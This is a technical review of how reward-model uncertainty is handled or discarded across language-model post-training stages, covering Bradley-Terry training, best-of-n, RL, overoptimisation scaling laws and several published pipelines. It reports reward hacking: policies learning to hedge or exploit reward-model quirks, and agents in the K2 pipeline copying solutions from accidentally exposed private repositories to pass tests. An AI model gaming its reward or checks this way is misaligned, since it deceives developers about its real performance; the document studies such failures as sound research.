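# Reward-model uncertainty across the stages of language-model post-training

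## Reward models and the stages that use their scores

Post-training turns a language model that has already been trained on a very large amount of web text into an assistant that answers questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into instruction tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format; preference training, which teaches the model what people like; and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Preference training needs a measure of qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear. Developers usually get that measure from a reward model, which is trained on judgements of answers and takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. They use the score to pick answers, train the language model and compare finished models.

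A reward model gives each answer a single score with no error bar, even though it often scores answers quite unlike those in its training data. Reward uncertainty is how far an answer's true reward may plausibly lie from that score. Whether this uncertainty can affect the final model depends on the inputs and outputs of each post-training stage.

### One prompt, from annotator to benchmark

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Someone asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator prefers GPT-4's answer.

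In preference collection, an annotator compares two or more answers to a prompt and labels the preferred one. The label does not record whether the annotator cared about accuracy, length or a cautious tone, how strong the preference was, or how many other people would have agreed.

Reward-model training receives thousands of these labels and returns a scoring function $r(x,y)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. Developers usually build it from an existing language model by swapping the output layer for one that produces a single number. The standard link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

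$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Training makes the observed labels as likely as possible by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over all pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. If the trained model scores the Ramaphosa answer 1.4 and the Zuma answer −0.6, the margin of 2 gives a predicted probability of 0.88 that a judge prefers the Ramaphosa answer. A margin of 0 would give 0.5. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the prediction, because the formula uses only their difference. Since annotators compare answers to the same prompt, their labels also do not determine how scores on different prompts compare.

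Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to use the scores. It receives a prompt, $n$ answers from the policy (the language model that developers are training or sampling from) and a score for each, and it returns the top-scoring answer:

$$y = y_{k^*}, \qquad k^* = \arg\max_{k \le n} \, r(x, y_k)$$

No weights change, yet the answers that come out follow a different distribution from the ones that went in. Researchers measure the shift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over answers from the new distribution $\pi$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the model they started from. For best-of-n the usual figure is

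$$D_{\text{KL}} \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

about 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. Many papers treated this as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other: the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ rises. For long answers, where $n$ samples hardly ever repeat, the formula is close to the truth.

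Reinforcement learning does change the weights. It receives prompts, the policy's own answers and their scores, and returns a new policy. The usual target is the KL-regularised objective,

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

in which the KL penalty, with strength $\beta$, keeps the policy from drifting too far from the reference. The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form, $\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and the exponential makes it very sensitive to scoring errors. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that the reward model overrates by 0.5 gets $e^5$, or roughly 150, times the weight it should have relative to other answers. Real algorithms only approach this optimum. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) does so in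 deliberately small steps. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) draws several answers to each prompt and trains on each one's reward relative to the rest of the group.

Offline preference training uses a fixed set of chosen and rejected answers. Its best-known form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy directly on these pairs without a separate reward model, replacing the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula with $\beta \log \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Scores can still affect how the pairs are labelled, because developers often use a model rather than a person to choose the better answer. Unless they also store the score margin, the dataset doesn't distinguish a margin of 0.01 from a margin of 5.

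Distillation trains a policy to imitate the output of a teacher, or of a procedure that takes too much compute to run every time. Lambert describes a common version, rejection sampling, in which developers generate perhaps 10 to 30 answers per prompt, keep those with the highest scores and fine-tune on them as if a person had written them as examples. The new policy learns only from the text, not from the scores. Some developers keep the best answer to each prompt. Others keep the highest-scoring answers across all prompts, which relies on comparisons between prompts that Bradley-Terry training does not determine.

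Evaluation, the last stage, takes answers from finished models and produces a win rate or a benchmark score, often with another model as judge. Reward models also have their own benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing earns 25%. The best model in its results averaged 84.1 across six domains. Benchmarks of this kind check whether the right answer got the top score, but they don't measure how confident the reward model should have been.

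### Two meanings of 0.5

One part of RewardBench 2 consists of questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model that gives "red" and "green" the same score correctly predicts a preference of 0.5. But a reward model can also predict 0.5 because its training data did not cover the subject, for example when a model trained on everyday chat scores two proofs in an obscure branch of geometry.

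The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses a coin to explain the difference between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Before anyone has tossed the coin, a person may not know whether it is fair. This uncertainty is epistemic because it comes from limited data or knowledge, and more data could reduce it. After ten thousand tosses, the person may know that the coin is fair and still have no better forecast for the next toss than 50%. The remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, which means it comes from the spread in the outcomes themselves. For a reward model, the outcomes are judgements, and they vary mostly because annotators disagree. If half of the annotators like short answers and half like full ones, collecting more labels will not change that split.

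A standard decomposition of variance separates the two. Let $Y$ be 1 if the judge prefers the first answer and 0 otherwise, and let $\theta$ range over the reward models that are plausible given the training data. Then

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big(\text{Var}(Y \mid \theta)\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

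If there are only two plausible reward models and both predict 0.5, the epistemic term is 0 and the aleatoric term is 0.25. If one predicts 0.95 and the other 0.05, the average prediction is still 0.5 and the total variance is still 0.25, but about 0.20 of that variance is epistemic. Someone who sees only the average prediction cannot tell these cases apart.

The score margin describes how one-sided the reward model predicts a judgement will be. It does not measure epistemic uncertainty, so the margin can be large even where the model has learned little. For example, a model can return a margin of 3, a predicted preference of 0.95, on answers far outside its training data, while a second model trained on the same data with a different random seed might return −1. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, therefore distinguishes between methods that derive uncertainty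 from the score margin and methods that model uncertainty about the reward itself.

The term "reward variance" is used for two different quantities. In the usual Bradley-Terry set-up, each answer has one fixed true reward and all the randomness is in the label, so any uncertainty about the reward is epistemic. Some researchers instead give each reward its own distribution and train the model to predict that distribution's variance, which, as *RewardUQ* points out, is aleatoric. Only the epistemic variance should shrink as labels accumulate.

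*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that some epistemic uncertainty remains however much data is collected from the same source, and that only data from a different source can reduce it. This seems true of reward models in reinforcement learning. More comparisons between the reference policy's answers may do little to reduce uncertainty about the unusual answers that a heavily trained policy will produce later.

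Ordinary reward-model training collapses annotator disagreement into a single score for each answer, and no later stage can recover the disagreement from that score. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) restates a theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues that applies when preferences depend on something the model cannot observe, such as who is asking, and training draws its pairs uniformly. Under these conditions, the fitted scores rank answers by their average chance of winning a comparison, regardless of how much people gain or lose. Suppose 60% of users slightly prefer a terse answer and 40% badly need the full one. The terse answer wins most comparisons and gets the higher score, though the full one may do more good overall.

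### Overoptimisation and the gold reward model

Overoptimisation occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. In the South African example, the labels might train a reward model to score caveats as highly as correct names, and a policy trained hard against it could learn to hedge every answer. Lambert mentions wordy, confident answers that score well without being helpful, and policies that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores.

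Measuring this requires knowing true quality at every point of training, and collecting that many human judgements costs too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold reward model, in place of human annotators. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used 90% of them to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score throughout. Later studies have reused this design many times.

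The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on climbing. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the team fitted

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. They chose the best-of-n curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning worked much like stopping early: it halted the policy sooner on the same curve and did not lift the curve. The team warned that this finding could be sensitive to training settings.

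Independent noise in the proxy score does not explain the fall in gold reward. Gao and colleagues considered a proxy score equal to the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the reward and noise have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold reward on average, so gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy score but does not fall. A decline requires a different kind of error, such as one that grows as the policy's answers become less like those the reward model was trained on. An uncertainty estimate that gives every answer the same error bar leaves their ranking unchanged, so to be useful it must be larger where the proxy is more wrong.

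In the 2022 experiments, the answer with the higher gold score always won the comparison, so the data contained no annotator disagreement. Experiments that keep this rule can test how a method handles a proxy's epistemic uncertainty, but not how it handles aleatoric uncertainty.

Later work with different setups has found the same broad pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold measure and found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and related methods, so overoptimization occurs even without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and also tested noisy labels. It found that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where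 $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget. Under that law, ten times as many comparisons raise the useful KL budget by only about 2.3 units.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) applied the design to judges that write out a verdict, using a 32-billion-parameter gold judge for creative writing. One policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs, but in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak rating. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not explain this result. Still, accuracy on a fixed test set is evidently not enough to predict how well a reward model will work as a training signal, and the same could be true of an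 uncertainty estimate that looks good on such a set.

### What a stage can do with uncertainty

Several reward models trained for the same task form an ensemble, the most common source of uncertainty estimates. Suppose an ensemble of five scores two answers to the same prompt. Answer A averages 2.0, with scores from 0 to 4. Answer B averages 1.7, with all five scores between 1.6 and 1.8. A stage that uses these scores has six options.

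| Option | What the stage does | Result for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | Uses one reward model's score and ignores the spread | The winner depends on which model it uses |
| Collapse | Reduces the five scores to one number, such as the mean | A wins, 2.0 to 1.7 |
| Subtract a penalty | Lowers a score by an amount that grows with the spread | B wins if the penalty is large enough |
| Reweight examples | Gives doubtful examples less weight in training, or none | The pair "A beats B" counts for little |
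| Ask for another judgement | Sends doubtful cases to a person or a stronger judge | Someone compares A and B again |
| Pass it on | Hands the spread, or all five scores, to the next stage | The next stage can still choose any of these options |

*RewardUQ* lists published methods that use uncertainty to penalise, filter or reweight, and others that use it to choose which answers to label. A few add a bonus for uncertainty instead of a penalty, to make the policy explore. Subtracting a penalty is called pessimism, and there are several formulas for it.

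A penalty lets uncertainty affect the score, but the next stage still receives only a single number. If the penalty lowers A's score to 1.2, the next stage receives the same input as it would for a mediocre answer that all five models scored at 1.2. Propagating uncertainty, in the strict sense, means passing it on in a form that can change what the next stage does.

Collapsing an ensemble's scores into their mean can also improve a model without any use of uncertainty, since the mean of five scores is usually more accurate than any one of them. An experiment that compares a penalised ensemble with a single reward model therefore combines the effect of better scores with the effect of using uncertainty. It is fairer to compare the penalised ensemble with the plain mean of the same ensemble.

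## What published pipelines do with reward uncertainty

Many developers followed the pattern OpenAI set with InstructGPT in 2022. OpenAI fine-tuned a language model on human demonstrations, trained a reward model on comparisons, and ran reinforcement learning against the reward model's score. No stage estimated how wrong a score might be. The KL penalty gave some protection, and Liu, Shi and Sun credit it with stabilising training when the reward model is noisy or misspecified. But it penalises distance from the reference policy at one fixed rate, whether or not the reward model's training data covered the subject of an answer.

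Some developers have since dropped even the KL penalty. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six fully open models from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The team ran reinforcement learning for the largest model without a KL penalty, using rewards from sources that the InstructGPT recipe barely used.

### Where the reward now comes from

Reinforcement learning on "verifiable or rubric-graded rewards" is now a standard stage of post-training, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). A verifiable reward comes from a program, such as a set of unit tests for code. A rubric is a list of criteria that a language-model judge marks one at a time.

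*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using rules and test cases where a program can check the answer. For other tasks, DeepSeek has replaced reward models that output only a number with a generative reward model, which is a language model that reasons in text before giving a verdict. The policy itself serves as this reward model, and DeepSeek trains its judging and answering together. The company calls the resulting scores highly robust and says the method needs few human annotations, but it gives no comparison with a conventional reward model alongside the claim. A policy that grades its own answers may repeat its errors when grading. If its training data leads it to name Jacob Zuma as South Africa's current president, it may also mark that answer correct, whereas a separately trained judge might not.

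For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA built a separate judge by training an existing 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, with reinforcement learning on human comparisons, to write out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers and then score them. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same method for its judge. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) applies preference-based reinforcement learning after two stages of training on tasks with checkable outcomes, to improve instruction following and the general quality of interaction. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA also used a generative reward model to pick the answers that went into its chat training data.

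The K2 Team's largest model began as five specialists, each with its own reward:

| Specialist | What produces the reward |
|---|---|
| Search | A judge compares the submitted answer with a reference answer |
| Tool use | Programs inspect the final state of a database, and a judge marks further checks |
| Knowledge work | A judge inspects the finished files against the task's criteria |
| Reasoning | Rules cover code, logic and multiple choice; a judge covers maths and science where rules fall short |
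| Instruction following | Programs check explicit constraints, and a judge marks rubrics and factual answers |

All five get at least part of their reward from a language-model judge, even those whose tasks seem easiest to check. According to Nain's summary *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot also combined verifiable rewards with a rubric that Kimi K2 applied to its own answers.

Checkers now provide a large share of the reward, and pipelines rely less on reward models that output a single number. They still use learned judgement, however. NVIDIA's judges learn from human comparisons, and a general-purpose model that grades answers against a rubric can be wrong, just as a Bradley-Terry model can.

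### Which stages receive any uncertainty

In the table below, "used" means doubt about a score changes what the stage does. "Collapsed" means several judgements become one number before the stage uses them. "Discarded" means the stage acts on scores, or on something derived from them, and ignores their possible error. "Not reported" means the developer's account of the stage does not cover how it handles uncertainty. A dash means there is no entry for that stage.

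| Pipeline | Source of reward | Choosing training data | Reinforcement learning | Merging or distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Learned scorer | – | Discarded | – |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | Checkers, judges, generative reward model | Discarded | Collapsed | – |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | Generative reward model for chat | – | Collapsed | – |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | Checkers, generative reward model | Discarded | Not reported | Discarded |
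| *DeepSeek-V4* | Checkers, policy as rubric-guided judge | Not reported | Not reported | Discarded |
| *K2-Horizon* | Checkers, judges, rubrics | Used to remove faulty tasks | Collapsed; used when a judge refuses | Discarded |

Apart from InstructGPT, these are open-weight models from three developers. They don't show how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their closed models today, or how other open families such as Qwen, Olmo and Gemma are trained. Developers may also have used methods that are "not reported" here. For example, DeepSeek could be sampling ten verdicts for every answer and penalising answers whose verdicts vary.

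Both entries marked "used" belong to the K2 Team. Before training its reasoning specialist, the team removed tasks with a wrong reference answer and ambiguous questions with several correct answers. It made this decision about doubtful rewards once, then treated every remaining task as fully reliable.

During training, the judge for that specialist sometimes abstained from scoring an answer. The team excluded such answers from the gradient update instead of giving them a zero, which would have taught the policy to avoid them. This counts as propagating uncertainty, though very coarsely, because the lack of a reliable score changes the reinforcement learning update. If the judge had made a wild guess instead, its score would have been used like any other.

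The team explains why it drops the entire group of answers to a prompt when a sandbox crashes. Recording a zero for the crashed attempt would train the policy on a failure it did not cause. Dropping only that attempt would bias the baseline, because crashes happen more often in long or tool-heavy attempts. The same argument seems to apply when a judge refuses to score an answer. A judge is presumably more likely to refuse an answer about toxic chemicals than one about geometry, and a detailed answer than a vague one. Yet for refusals the team describes masking only the affected answer.

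How a pipeline treats missing scores can matter a great deal. The team left out attempts that ran past the length limit when it averaged the search specialist's training reward, and that average rose from 55.4% to 61.8%. If those attempts count as zeros, the average rose only from 47.6% to 47.9%.

These examples show that a developer adopted a practice, but not that masking refusals improved the model, because the K2 Team does not compare runs with and without masking.

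### Several verdicts from one judge

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* has a judge score each answer several times, which looks like a first step toward an uncertainty estimate. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt. To avoid comparing all 120 possible pairs, NVIDIA arranges the answers in a circle and compares only neighbours, which leaves 16 pairs. The judge sees each pair in both orders because language models tend to favour an answer for its position. Each answer therefore gets four helpfulness scores from 1 to 5, two from each of its pairs.

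NVIDIA then averages the judge's scores. An answer with scores of 4, 4, 3 and 3 gets a reward of 3.5, and so does an answer with 5, 2, 5 and 2. The judge was much less consistent about the second answer, but averaging discards that information before reinforcement learning.

The average then goes into a formula that also rewards brevity. The shortest answer in a group can gain up to one point over the longest. The answer with the shortest reasoning and the one with the shortest final text each get another half point if their averaged scores are in roughly the top fifth of the group. NVIDIA reports that these adjustments cut verbosity by 30% without a loss of accuracy. The adjustments stay the same size however much the judge's scores varied, so when noise makes two answers differ by half a point, their lengths can easily determine which one scores higher.

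NVIDIA could have passed on the variance of the four scores at almost no cost, since it had already paid for the judgements. But that variance would understate the real uncertainty. All four scores come from one model, and any mistake that the model makes consistently appears in all of them. If each score has error variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the mean of $m$ scores has error variance

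$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.5, four scores reduce the error variance to $0.625\,\sigma^2$. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* compares all pairs of answers instead of only neighbours. With 16 answers and each pair judged in both orders, this would give 30 scores per answer and an error variance of about $0.52\,\sigma^2$. More verdicts from the same judge could not reduce the variance below $0.5\,\sigma^2$, even though agreement among them would appear to keep improving.

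By this point, training the judge has already removed some of the disagreement between people. For each comparison in the training data, the judge predicts a ranking from 1 (the first answer is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). Part of its training reward is $-|P_r - G_r|$, where $P_r$ is the predicted ranking and $G_r$ the human one. Suppose that, among comparisons the judge cannot tell apart, people gave a 2 in 60% of cases and a 5 in 40%. Predicting 2 gives an average error of 1.2, compared with 1.4 for predicting 3 and 1.8 for predicting 5. The best prediction is 2, as it would be if everyone had said 2, because predicting the median always minimises the average absolute error. The prediction therefore doesn't show that people disagreed.

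### Strength of preference

That ranking from 1 to 6 records something an ordinary preference label lacks: how much better one answer is. Developers can build such information into a conventional reward model with a margin $m$ that grows with the stated strength of the preference:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big).$$

The loss then pushes the scores of "much better" pairs further apart than those of "slightly better" pairs. This adds useful information about the size of a difference, but not about how sure anyone is of it. Ten annotators can all agree that one answer is slightly better, or they can split evenly over which is better, each with a strong preference. The margins affect the scores the reward model learns, but the trained model still outputs only one score per answer.

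NVIDIA uses preference strength in an odd way in *Nemotron 3 Nano*. During reinforcement learning, the ranking $s_r$ matters only if the judge gave both answers the same helpfulness score. The first answer then gains $3.5 - s_r$ points and the second loses as many, so the gap between them becomes $7 - 2s_r$. If the judge scores both answers 4 but ranks the first as clearly better, with $s_r = 2$, the scores become 5.5 and 2.5, a gap of 3. If the judge had scored them 4 and 3 with the same ranking, the gap would have stayed at 1.

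Equal scores together with a clear preference suggest that the judge is inconsistent about this pair. An uncertainty-aware rule would shrink the gap or query the judge again, but this rule triples the gap, turning a possible sign of uncertainty into a stronger training signal. Averaging over a second match and the reversed order softens the effect, and NVIDIA presents the formula simply as a tie-breaker, so it may rarely matter in practice.

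### Choosing prompts by the spread of rewards

Developers often select prompts according to how much the rewards vary across the policy's answers. GRPO makes this natural. In the K2 Team's version, an answer with reward $r_i$ in a group of $G$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If all the rewards are equal, the group has nothing to teach, and the team discards it. It also tried each reasoning task eight times beforehand and removed those that the model solved seven or eight times, then took the 7,500 hardest of the rest. NVIDIA filters out tasks that its starting model always solves and moves from easier to harder ones as training goes on. In *Nemotron 3 Nano*, this schedule gave steadier learning than random sampling.

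Widely spread rewards on a prompt usually mean that the policy is inconsistent, not that the reward is uncertain. If 8 of 16 programs pass a reliable set of tests, the spread is as large as it can be, but there may be no doubt about any individual result. The spread can also be zero when the error is large, as when all 16 answers to a prompt contain the same false claim and the judge gives each of them 0.9.

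Writing each reward as true quality plus an error, $r_i = q_i + e_i$, makes the difference plain. When quality and error are independent, the variance across answers is

$$\text{Var}(r) = \text{Var}(q) + \text{Var}(e).$$

Any error that all the answers share cancels out. Errors that differ between answers remain, and with only one score per answer, they can't be separated from real differences in quality. Scoring the same answer repeatedly would help to estimate $\text{Var}(e)$, which is why NVIDIA's four scores were more useful than their mean alone.

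Selecting groups by reward spread can even favour the judge's mistakes. The K2 Team's search specialist makes 32 attempts at each task, and a judge decides whether each submitted answer matches the reference. If the policy cannot yet solve a task and the judge accepts 2% of wrong answers, independently each time, the chance of at least one false success is $1 - 0.98^{32}$, or 48%. Those groups would pass the filter only because of the judge's errors. In a group with exactly one false success, that answer's advantage is $\sqrt{31}$, about 5.6, while each of the other 31 gets about −0.2. The 2% is invented, but the same problem arises with any judge that occasionally accepts wrong answers on hard tasks, which developers deliberately look for.

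Graded rewards have a related problem. Suppose four answers are equally good and a judge scores them 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.74. The last answer's advantage is 1.73, the same as if the scores were 0, 0, 0 and 1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. The K2 Team's judge for knowledge work gives graded rewards, so small variations in its scores are enough to stop a group from counting as uniform. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) turned off the division when training with graded scores in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*.

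### Merged weights and distilled teachers

Averaging the weights of several reward models produces one reward model. For a linear scorer, $r_i(x,y) = \eta_i^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ turns the prompt and answer into a list of features and $\eta_i$ holds the weights of model $i$, the result is exactly the same as averaging the scores:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \eta_i^\top \phi(x,y) = \Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \eta_i\Big)^{\!\top} \phi(x,y).$$

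For large neural networks, averaging the weights of several reward models only approximates averaging their scores, and the approximation depends on the models having stayed close to a common starting point. The merged model takes no more compute to run than one of the original models and may be more accurate. But merging collapses the ensemble before it scores any answers, so the disagreement between the models is lost.

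The K2 Team also merges weights, but the models it merges are policies. It combined its five specialists into one model. For each parameter, it averaged the changes from the specialists that had altered it, or used a related method for the parts that all five had altered. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, the merged model scored 68.1%, against 62.5% for the search specialist and 59.2% for the starting model. On a banking task, it kept only part of the specialist's gain, scoring 19.5% against the specialist's 24.0%. By this stage, any errors the five sets of judges made are already in the weights. The merging rule uses no rewards and has no information about how reliable each set of judges was.

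DeepSeek and NVIDIA combine specialists by distillation instead. The student writes an answer, and a specialist teacher supplies the probability that it would have given to each next token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

over more than ten teachers $\pi_{E_i}$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and the weights $w_i$ typically depend on how important each teacher is. It could have used only the probability of the token that the student actually chose. In *DeepSeek-V4*, it went to considerable engineering trouble to use the teacher's probabilities for the entire vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens, because the cheaper method made training unstable.

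The teacher passes on a full distribution over its next token, but this distribution does not measure uncertainty about the reward. A teacher trained on rewards from an erratic judge can have a distribution as sharply peaked as one trained on rewards from a reliable judge. Under the KL-regularised objective, the ideal teacher depends on the scores alone, so two judges that gave identical scores would produce identical teachers, however different their error rates.

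To choose chat examples for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA sampled several candidate answers from another developer's model and used its own generative reward model to select the best. As in other rejection sampling, the policy then learned from the selected answers, not from the scores.

### The uncertainty left in checkers

A program can count words without error, but it is still uncertain whether passing the check means that the answer is good. In one training task for *Nemotron 3 Nano*, the policy summarises a document in a prescribed data format. It earns the reward if the output matches the format exactly, and NVIDIA chose, for simplicity, not to reward the content. A false summary in the correct format therefore earns the full reward. Scoring it repeatedly would not reveal the error, because the checker would return the same result each time.

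Checks can also fail because of accidents in the surrounding system. The K2 Team gave its sandboxes an access token so that agents could make more requests to GitHub. By an oversight, the token also gave access to the team's private repositories, where agents could find solutions to their own tasks and pass the tests by copying them. The team later audited successful runs on one coding benchmark to see whether they had really solved the task.

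Rewards computed by a fixed rule still involve judgement calls. The K2 Team trained its model to admit ignorance by giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.25 for "I don't know". On a question that has an answer, a policy with probability $p$ of being right should attempt it when $p$ exceeds 0.25. The rule takes account of the policy's own uncertainty but not of uncertainty in the reward, because it treats the reference answer as certainly correct. If the reference is wrong or out of date, a policy that gives the true answer gets 0, when "I don't know" would have scored 0.25.

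### The uncertainty left in rubrics

Rubrics work for more tasks than programs do, but they reintroduce the judge's errors on individual criteria. Weng and colleagues have the judge answer "yes", "part" or "no" for each criterion, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. A 0.5 should mean that the answer partly meets the criterion, but a judge may well also choose it when uncertain, and the total score does not distinguish the two cases.

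Their full reward combines the rubric score $s_r$, an overall impression $s_g$ and the share of automatic checks passed $s_c$:

$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, an answer with scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 1.0 gets a combined score of 0.7, the same as an answer that scores 0.7 on everything. The first answer follows its instructions, but the judge's overall impression of it is poor. It may have exploited the rubric, or the judge may be wrong. It would be worth reviewing, but the combined score alone doesn't distinguish it from the second answer.

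The combined reward works better than an unaided judge. It raised the same 35-billion-parameter judge's score on RewardBench 2 from 80.0 to 85.1, and policies trained on it improved on all five of the team's benchmarks. Because each component measures something different, this gain is only weak evidence about the value of uncertainty. The team also reduced the weight of the overall impression step by step during training. This resembles trusting a judge less as the policy moves away from familiar answers, but the schedule is fixed in advance and does not depend on which answers are hard for the judge.

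Some judges produce a usable sign of doubt along the way. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied scores of the form

$$D_{ik} = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No}),$$

where the probabilities are the judge's own for whether answer $i$ meets criterion $k$. A value near zero means that the judge was close to undecided. Keeping only the sign of $D_{ik}$ turns it into a plain yes or no. The team measured how often the total score put a whole group of answers in the right order, with Mistral-7B as the judge. On a dataset called PointRubric, the full scores succeeded for 75.3% of groups and the yes-or-no scores for 31.4%. On the harder RubricHub-6, the figures were 14.9% and 2.3%.

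Many of the extra failures are ties, which are common with yes-or-no scores and count as errors here. The result is still direct evidence that reducing a judge's confidence to yes or no too early can damage a ranking. It concerns only the step that adds the criteria into a total, and that total still goes on to reinforcement learning as a single number.

Adding up raw scores gives more influence to the criteria that judges are more confident about. Suppose a rubric weights formatting, accuracy and tone equally, but meeting the formatting criterion adds 30 to the score while meeting either of the others adds 8. An answer that meets only the formatting criterion then scores 30 and beats one that meets only the other two, which scores 16. Fan and colleagues found that pairs of answers came out in the right order 86.4% of the time when this imbalance favoured the worse answer, and 99.0% of the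 time when it favoured the better one.

Rescaling the criteria to have equal influence lowered the share of correct orderings on PointRubric from 75.3% to 70.3%, even with the true labels available. One reason is that rescaling has to magnify any criterion on which the judge barely distinguishes good answers from bad, which also magnifies its noise. Clipping keeps the graded scores but limits how far any one criterion can separate two answers. Of the methods the team compared, it ranked answers best and gave the best writing score when used as the reward in GRPO.

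Mistral-7B's figures also suggest that it was overconfident. On average, meeting a criterion raised $D$ by about 22, enough to move a judge from near-certain "no" to near-certain "yes". Yet the rate of "yes" verdicts was only 71 percentage points higher for answers that met a criterion than for answers that did not, compared with 100 for a perfect judge. A pipeline that used the judge's probabilities without correcting them would carry much of this overconfidence forward.

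## What theory says an uncertain reward should become

Most published pipelines reduce a judge's scores to one number before the policy learns from them. In theory, this is harmless if the developer cares only about average reward and has the right averages.

Suppose the preference data leave several reward functions plausible, and the developer has a posterior distribution over them, which gives each one a probability in light of the data. Averaging a policy's expected reward over that distribution gives

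$$\mathbb{E}_{r}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\bar r(x,y)\big], \qquad \bar r(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\mid \text{data}\big].$$

Expected reward is linear in $r$, so the average over possible reward functions and the average over responses can be taken in either order. The KL penalty does not depend on $r$. Every policy therefore has the same value as it would if the mean reward $\bar r$ were known to be the true reward, and the best policy is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\bar r/\beta}$, up to normalisation, however large the uncertainty around $\bar r$.

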